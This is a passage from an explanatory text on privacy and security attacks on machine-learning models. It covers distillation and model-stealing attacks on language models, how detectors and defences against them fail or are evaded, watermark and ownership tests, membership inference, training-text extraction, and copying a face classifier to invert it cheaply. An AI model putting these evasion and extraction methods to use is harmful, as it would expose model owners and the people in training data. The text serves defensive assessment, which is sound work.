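Differential privacy limits how much a trained model depends on any one record, but not what its answers reveal about its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the difference with a training program that discards its data and sets every weight to zero. Adding or removing a record changes nothing, so the program is perfectly private. The model answers every query with a confidence of 0.5, so the weighted sum of the features plus the offset is always ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. With $d$ features, an attacker can use $d + 1$ queries to work out that all the weights and the offset are zero, and so copy the model exactly.

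That model is useless, but the argument also applies to a useful one. Noise added during training changes the model's final weights, and the attacker then solves for those weights. Tramèr and colleagues suggested protecting the parameters themselves, so that an attacker could not use the answers to tell apart two models with nearly the same weights. They left open how to do this and how much noise it would take.

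Differential privacy still gives the training data some protection if someone steals the model. The guarantee covers anything computed from the model, including a copy, so inverting the copy can't reveal more about one training record than the guarantee allows. However, it also makes the model less accurate for honest users, as it would have for the warfarin patients.

### Watching for unusual traffic

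Defenders have to examine many queries together to detect a copying campaign, because a single query usually looks ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. The campaign becomes visible when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

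Mika Juuti and colleagues proposed an early detection method, PRADA, in 2018. It was meant for image classifiers, at a time when many attackers made artificial queries by repeatedly altering a few starting images. PRADA measures how far each new query is from the closest earlier one. For an ordinary customer's photographs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Artificial queries tend to lie at unnaturally regular distances, so PRADA raises an alarm when the distances stop fitting the curve.

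PRADA does not work well on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied it in its original form to language queries. It raised alarms for 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers.

Their own detector compares a whole batch of incoming queries, T, with a batch of past queries known to be normal, N. It turns each query into an embedding and measures the similarity $k$ of every pair, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. It then computes a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, here in its squared form:

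$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k(N,N) + \bar k(T,T) - 2\,\bar k(N,T)$$

The bars stand for averages over pairs. Suppose two normal queries have an average similarity of 0.30. If the incoming batch is also normal, all three averages are about 0.30 and the result is about 0. If the incoming queries all probe one skill, they might have an average similarity of 0.50 to each other and 0.25 to normal queries, which gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. The service can estimate how much the statistic normally varies by comparing normal batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

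Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. It flagged 0.3% of the normal batches and every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. It caught 90.5% of all attack batches on average, including those diluted with normal traffic. Six older methods, adapted to the same task, wrongly flagged between 7.3% and 16.8% of normal batches. In another test, attackers who chose their queries to look more normal were somewhat harder to detect, but the accuracy of their copies fell from 76% to 67%.

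With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a service that checks 100,000 batches a day, ten of them from attackers, will catch at most ten attacks and wrongly flag about 300 normal batches. Closing accounts automatically would therefore mostly punish honest customers, so an alarm is better treated as a reason to investigate. The drawback of investigating is that the service has to keep and examine what people ask. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which the fraudulent accounts often imitated, so genuine students and researchers have to provide more proof of who they are.

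The detector needs a clean, current sample of normal traffic. When the researchers mixed attack queries into that sample, the detector wrongly flagged up to 93.9% of normal batches. A change in what customers ask could also cause false alarms. Much of the normal traffic in these tests was unusually narrow, such as film reviews sent to a film-review classifier, so attack queries on other subjects stand out more than they would among requests to a general chatbot.

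*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector again in October, as one of ten defences. The detector flagged all 20 batches from an attack that expands a few starting questions with templates and follow-ups, but none of the 20 from an attack that sends a fixed list made up mostly of real chat requests. Two of the detector's designers worked on this study, so they were reporting their own method's failure. However, the batches were much smaller than in the first study, which makes detection harder.

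The October study measured false alarms on only four normal batches, so its 0% rate is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flags half of all normal batches would still have a 1 in 16 chance of flagging none of the four.

### Changing the answers

A service can also change its answers so that a student model trained on them learns less. It can reword them, cut them short or mix in wrong ones. Antidistillation sampling is subtler and relies on a language model usually having several acceptable next tokens. Suppose "so" has a probability of 0.40 and "therefore" 0.38. The service uses a stand-in model to estimate which token would help the student less, and makes that token more likely to be chosen. A reader would hardly notice, but over thousands of tokens these choices are meant to impair the student's training.

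Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine settings of the simpler defences in March. The target was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The attacker trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its answers to 10,000 questions, of which 3,000 were on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and the rest on general tasks. Jiang also scored the target's own answers after each defence, which shows what a paying customer would get. Here are the strongest settings of each kind, with the last column calculated from the reported losses:

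| Defence | Copy's maths score | Copy's programming score | Target's own maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| 30% deliberately wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Most of these defences hurt customers more than they hurt the copy. Deliberate errors lowered the target's maths score by 18 points and the copy's by one. Rewording also lowered the target's programming score by about 12%, probably because rewritten code often breaks. Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly weakened the copy, and it did so only in mathematics. Code may be harder to protect because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

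Jiang concludes that a defence of this kind can protect a model only by making it less useful, but the result for removed reasoning is weaker evidence for this than it seems. As Jiang describes it, the defence removes the reasoning after the model has written it, which should leave the final answer as accurate as before. The fall in accuracy from 78.4% to 12.6% therefore suggests that the process lost or damaged many answers, or that the target model had to answer without reasoning. A service that reasons privately and returns an intact answer might lose far less accuracy. The copy might also lose less, since some of its decline could come from training on damaged answers.

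Jiang says only that the smaller model scored well above 31.4% before training. An attacker who saw that a copy had become worse than the model it started from would discard the copy, so in practice this defence could stop the attacker from improving the model but couldn't do lasting harm.

The October study tested three more sophisticated defences: antidistillation sampling; DOGe, which retrains the part of a model that chooses the next token; and Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each complete answer before releasing it. The target was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the copies started from a 7-billion-parameter one and learned from 1,000 answers. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on six standard tests.

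| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates answers to a fixed list of questions | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Generates its own further questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest fall was 3.5 points, and in two cases the copy did slightly better with the defence in place. A provider that had tested antidistillation sampling only against the second attack would have overestimated how well it works.

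These small differences could also mean that the copies learned little from the target even without a defence. In a related test with Llama models, imitating 100 answers gave an average accuracy of 60.7%, and imitating 10,000 gave 60.5%. Most of that ability probably came from the starting model, which the study doesn't score separately. The Qwen copies did not sound much like their target either. On a similarity scale where unrelated sentences score about 0, copies made without a defence scored between −0.02 and 0.14. A fair test needs an attack that clearly works when there is no defence, because otherwise the defence has little to prevent.

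Both studies also scored their copies immediately after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that some defences that look effective at that stage fail once the attacker trains the copy further.

### What Anthropic's 90 to 99% measures

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning, block attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts more expensive. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, quotes a more exact result, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is equivalent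 to a cut of 90 to 99%.

The figure therefore measures how much of one kind of text Anthropic believes distillers obtained. A summary on the same web page describes the result as a cut of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation", which is a broader claim. Distillers can also train on final answers, which the token count excludes. Anthropic can count only the distillers it has identified, and some may have moved to another company's model.

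A 99% cut in data does not mean a 99% weaker copy. One percent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would be 160,000, slightly more than it attributed to DeepSeek. Testing whether the new methods protect Claude's abilities would require training one student model on what distillers could collect before and another on what they can collect now, then comparing the two.

Anthropic has been fairly open about the drawbacks of its defence. 许 reports that some developers have to update their software because new accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier context. The system that blocks extraction wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, which could still be up to 1,000 in every million, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A provider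 that does nothing keeps that income, so providers have a financial reason not to adopt this defence.

OpenAI reports an even larger improvement, but against attacks that its own testers ran. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These results show that the company fixed the weaknesses its testers knew about, but they don't measure how much real distillers still collect.

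### Watermarks and tests of ownership

If copying succeeds, the owner may want to prove it. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the owner hides in a model's answers, hoping that a copy will learn it. One method uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from that quarter. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 250 would come from the selected quarters by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14. A suspect model would be unlikely to produce 300 by chance.

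For honest users, a light watermark costs only an occasional second-best word. The greater cost falls on developers whom an unreliable test wrongly accuses.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether copies inherited this watermark. The test returns a p-value, the probability that a model that never learned the watermark would score at least as high by chance. They ran it on copies trained on marked answers and on copies trained on unmarked ones.

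| Attack | p-value, unmarked answers | p-value, marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates answers to a fixed list of questions | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| Trains the copy to prefer the target's answers | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| Generates its own further questions | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The copy trained on unmarked answers had no watermark to inherit, yet its p-value was about one in 38 million, almost the same as the marked copy's in the last row. An owner who tested only the marked copy would see that result as overwhelming proof. The p-value must rest on an assumption that failed. The test may treat every token as separate evidence, so a phrase that a model keeps repeating counts many times. The same error could incriminate a model that had never learned from the target.

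Two other watermarks left almost no trace in the copies. One gave no evidence of copying for two of the three attacks. The other was clearest in the copy made by the attack that generates its own questions, but an unmarked copy from another attack scored almost twice as high. A real campaign may collect millions of answers instead of 1,000, which could pass a watermark on more strongly. Attempts to remove the watermarks before training lowered the copies' average accuracy by up to 11 points.

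Other ownership tests need no watermark. DuFFin puts the same questions to the target and the suspect and counts how often they agree. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used 508 multiple-choice questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target:

| Suspect model | Trained on the target's answers? | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
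| Copy that generated its own questions | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the copies' starting point | No | 27.8% |
| Copy trained to prefer the target's answers | Yes | 25.4% |
| Copy that imitated answers to a fixed list | Yes | 25.2% |

The test gave its highest score to a model that was not a copy. That model comes from the same developer and model family as the target, so similar training could explain much of the agreement. When each copy was compared with each of the other models, the copy scored higher in only two of the 12 pairings. The test also tends to give more accurate models higher scores. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, will agree on at least 64% of the questions because both are right. Shared wrong answers would be better evidence of copying, unless both models had learned the same mistakes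 from the same public data.

Some false claims of ownership may be deliberate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues cite research on faking evidence of ownership, including a method of imitating another model's watermark. Even a genuine watermark shows only that marked text was in the suspect's training data. The developer might have collected that text from web pages where the owner's customers had posted it, without querying the target. Before accusing anyone, an owner should run the same test on copies trained without the watermark and on capable models that other companies built independently. The owner should also look for account records that link the suspect's developer to the queries.

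## Combining the tests into one judgement

A low score on a membership inference test rules out some risk, but it isn't enough to show that a model is safe. An assessor may still be tempted to run this test alone, because its simplest form takes only one query per record.

### What a membership score measures

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* scores an attack by its advantage, which is the share of training records the attack correctly labels as members minus the share of other records it wrongly labels as members. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. In one simple attack, the attacker queries the classifier with a record and guesses "member" if the returned label is right. The advantage then equals the classifier's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on new ones, a standard measure of overfitting. If the staff classifier gets all 280 training photographs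 right and 111 of the 120 others, the attack scores 1 − 0.925 = 0.075.

The membership attack in the opening example picked 170 of the 280 training photographs and 30 of the 120 others, an advantage of 0.61 − 0.25 = 0.36. A better attack may score higher on the same model, so a low score from one attack is only a lower limit on the risk.

A model can also reveal its training records without overfitting. In one experiment, researchers wrote malicious training software that added three made-up records for every real one, each computed from the real record and a secret key. To test whether a person's record was used in training, anyone with the record and the keys could compute the made-up inputs and check whether the model returned the matching labels. On large enough image classifiers, this attack had an advantage of about 0.9 or more, and the added records lowered accuracy by less than 5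 percentage points. For handwritten digits, the gap between training and test accuracy never exceeded 5 points, so the simple attack would have had an advantage of at most 0.05. An assessor without the keys would probably miss the leak, which is another reason to check the training software.

### When one attack implies another

The same paper proves that anyone with a successful attribute attack can turn it into a membership attack. The attacker hides the attribute, lets the attribute attack guess it, and calls the record a member if the guess is right. In the warfarin study, guesses about VKORC1 were right for about 58% of training patients and 55% of others, so this method would give a membership advantage of 0.03. This membership advantage always equals the attribute attack's own advantage, so if no possible membership attack has any advantage, no attribute attack can do better on people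 in the training data than on outsiders.

The reverse conversion, from a membership attack to an attribute attack, is weaker. The attacker can fill in the missing attribute with one of its $m$ possible values at random and check whether the completed record seems to be a member. This guarantees only $1/m$ of the membership advantage, or a third for a gene with three versions. Trying every value did better on the warfarin data and beat the direct attribute attack. But for a whole photograph, $m$ is so large that the guaranteed advantage is close to zero.

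These results measure only what an attack reveals about training members beyond what it reveals about everyone else. In an invented example, a dosing model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 mg for training patients and 10 mg for others. An attacker knows a patient's dose and wants to guess an attribute with two equally common values. If switching the attribute changes the predicted dose by τ, the guess is right with probability Φ(τ/2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

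| Change in dose, τ | Right for training patients | Right for others | Attribute advantage | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 58% | 54% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 14 mg | 92% | 76% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 60 mg | 100% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.32 |

The membership attack uses only the size of the model's error, so its score doesn't depend on τ. In the last row, the attacker learns almost everyone's attribute, but the attribute advantage is close to zero. If the errors were 10 mg for all patients, both advantages would be exactly zero and the attacker would still be right 99.9% of the time. The paper credits such guesses to patterns in the population rather than to the model, a view that Jayaraman and Evans questioned.

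The membership score misses even more for faces. A membership test on the staff classifier compares training photographs with other photographs of the same 40 people. If the classifier responded to both sets the same way, the test would score zero, but an attacker could still recover Anna's likeness from the weights. By contrast, the network that Torp and colleagues trained on shuffled names memorised its labels but resisted inversion.

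### Extracting text from a language model

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) make a related argument about language models in *Beyond Indistinguishability*. They study the extraction of training text, in which an attacker supplies the start of an email or book passage and the model continues it word for word. Researchers also use "extraction" for copying a model, but here the attacker obtains some of its training data.

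Membership tests and differential privacy both concern how much training on a passage changes the model's behaviour. Someone who wants the text cares only about how likely the model is to produce it. If $p_0$ is the chance of producing the passage without having trained on it, differential privacy limits the chance after training to

$$p_1 \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p_0}$$

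plus a small allowance for failure that some versions of the guarantee include. A second formula, $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, limits an attacker's advantage at telling whether the passage was in the data. The two limits can point in opposite directions:

| Passage | ε | $p_0$ | Limit on membership advantage | Limit on chance of extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous quotation | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 52.5% |
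| Random password | 10 | one in a billion | over 0.999 | one in 45,000 |

Liu and colleagues prove their claim by showing that either limit can be the larger. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of actual risks, because a real model may stay far below both limits. However, two extreme cases show that either actual risk can also be the larger. A training program that ignores its data and always returns a model that reproduces the same novel has perfect differential privacy, with ε = 0. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" to whether a certain record was in its training data reveals membership completely but can't reproduce any text.

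Reciting the novel would be a copyright problem, but it would reveal nothing about the training data. Liu and colleagues also found that some passages outside the training data were easy to extract. An assessor concerned with privacy therefore needs both the chance of extraction and an estimate of $p_0$, for example from a model that was not trained on the text.

Evaluators can estimate how many tries extraction would take from how highly the model ranks each correct token. A token in fourth place can have a probability of at most 1/4, because three others are at least as likely. If the ranks in a five-token passage are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the chance of producing it is at most 1/8, so an attacker should expect to need at least eight tries, and usually more.

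In tests with GPT-2 and a collection of company emails, the most accurate membership test was the least reliable guide to how easily a passage could be extracted. It compared the target model with a reference model, which cancels out the passage's predictability, and predictable passages are often easy to extract. A simpler test based only on the target model's loss was a better guide. Training with differential privacy reduced extraction, but lowering ε further helped little.

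### Copying the classifier before inverting it

Separate scores can also miss an attack that combines two steps. Tramèr and colleagues copied a softmax classifier of the same 40 faces that Fredrikson and colleagues used, then ran white-box inversion on the copy. The results looked identical to those from the original. They report that making the copy took 41,216 queries and that inverting all 40 faces then required no more. They estimated that inverting the original directly would take about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 in all, which is 20 times as many as the combined attack used.

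The estimate for direct inversion is probably too low, because 20,608 queries are enough for only one gradient and the white-box search took 5.6 steps on average. Every search starts from the same blank image and each answer contains all 40 confidence values, so a careful attacker could use one set of 20,608 queries for everyone's first step. The other 4.6 steps per person bring the total to about 3.8 million queries.

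| Way to get all 40 faces | Queries | Cost at 50 cents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion, one gradient per face | 824,000 | $412 |
| Direct inversion, 5.6 steps with a shared first step | 3.8 million | $1,900 |
| Copy first, as reported | 41,216 | $21 |
| Copy first, by solving linear equations | 10,305 | $5 |

On these figures, copying the model first reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 90. The 41,216 figure is uncertain, because the paper uses it for both the number of queries and the number of equations. The paper describes the equations as too few to determine the 412,160 unknowns, but 41,216 queries with 40 values each would supply more than enough. If 41,216 is the number of equations, about 1,030 queries would have produced them, and the reduction would be even larger.

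The owner can't see or slow down anything the attacker does with the copy. A daily limit that makes direct inversion impractical doesn't help if someone can still collect 10,305 answers. An assessor should therefore run white-box inversion on the best copy an outsider could feasibly make, even when the parameters are secret. SMILE uses the same sequence of copying and then inverting against deep networks, with some further queries to refine each face.

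### Harm to the owner and harm to people in the data

*Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) treats model stealing by itself as mainly an intellectual property concern. That is reasonable for a model that predicts Bitcoin prices, because its owner loses income but nobody's private information is at risk. The case is similar when a customer who already holds the training data steals a hyperparameter.

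Stealing a model threatens privacy when the copy makes it easier to learn about people, as it does with the face classifier. Kernel logistic regression is a more direct case because its parameters include training records. A copy made through queries can't contain more about Anna than the original's answers revealed, but the company can't control how others use that copy. If Anna leaves and asks the company to remove her data, it can retrain its own classifier without her photographs, but it can't change or delete the copy.

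### When a model counts as personal data

In the European Union, Anna's rights over the model itself depend on whether it contains personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. An attack that costs $5 is therefore much stronger evidence that the model contains personal data than one that costs $50,000.

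Veale and colleagues compare an invertible model to a file in which codes replace people's names. The file remains personal data if someone can use a separate list to reverse the codes, and an attacker's outside information can serve as that list. They argue that the same party need not hold both the model and the outside information, and that even the fact that someone is in a training set can be personal data. But they call it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw that those people would often struggle to prove. *Governing machine learning models* disputes their argument and objects to courts widening the definition of personal data to cover everything related to data.

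The comparison became harder in September 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. An assessor therefore has to consider who might obtain the model and what else they know.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across countries, gave regulators a more specific test in December 2024. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the training individuals from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators decide case by case, and the opinion gives no number for "insignificant". It also counts inaccurate personal data, so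 a blurry likeness could still matter. A low membership score alone can't satisfy this test.

The staff classifier seems to fail without any attack. The EDPB tells regulators to check that no answer relates to the people whose data trained the model, and every answer this classifier gives is the name of one of those people.

### The staff classifier on all three threats

Suppose the company offers the softmax version as a web service that accepts any image and returns all 40 confidence values unrounded. The inversion result comes from the 2015 line-up, which used the same type of model and the same photographs. The membership result comes from the invented example.

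| Threat | Result | Main harm | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Advantage of 0.36 | Shows which photographs the company used | Low, unless it had promised not to use them |
| Model inversion | 75% of line-up answers correct, against 17% by guessing | Reveals what each employee looks like | High |
| Model stealing | Near-perfect copy for $5 to $21 | Allows unlimited inversion, and practice at fooling the door | High |

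The overall exposure is high because a stranger can complete the most damaging sequence of attacks for very little money. Averaging the three results would hide this. A better membership score would also hide it, because even a score of zero would leave the other two results unchanged.

The door needs only a name, so the company can drop the confidence values without affecting honest users. If copying the model from labels alone again takes about 100 times as many queries, as in the 2016 tests, the attacker will need one to four million queries, which will cost about $500 to $2,000. Dropping the values therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

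Accepting images only from the door camera would help more. At five seconds per attempt, an attacker would have to stand at the entrance for 57 hours to make 41,216 queries, and still couldn't control each pixel. If the model runs inside the camera, the easiest remaining attack would be to steal the camera, because white-box inversion of this model takes 1.4 seconds per face. The company should move the model to a guarded server and repeat the tests with attacks adapted to the new setup.

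With those changes, the exposure to strangers would probably be low enough for an office door. But the answers would still be employees' names, so the model would not be anonymous under the EDPB's test, and the company might have to retrain it if Anna left and asked the company to remove her data.
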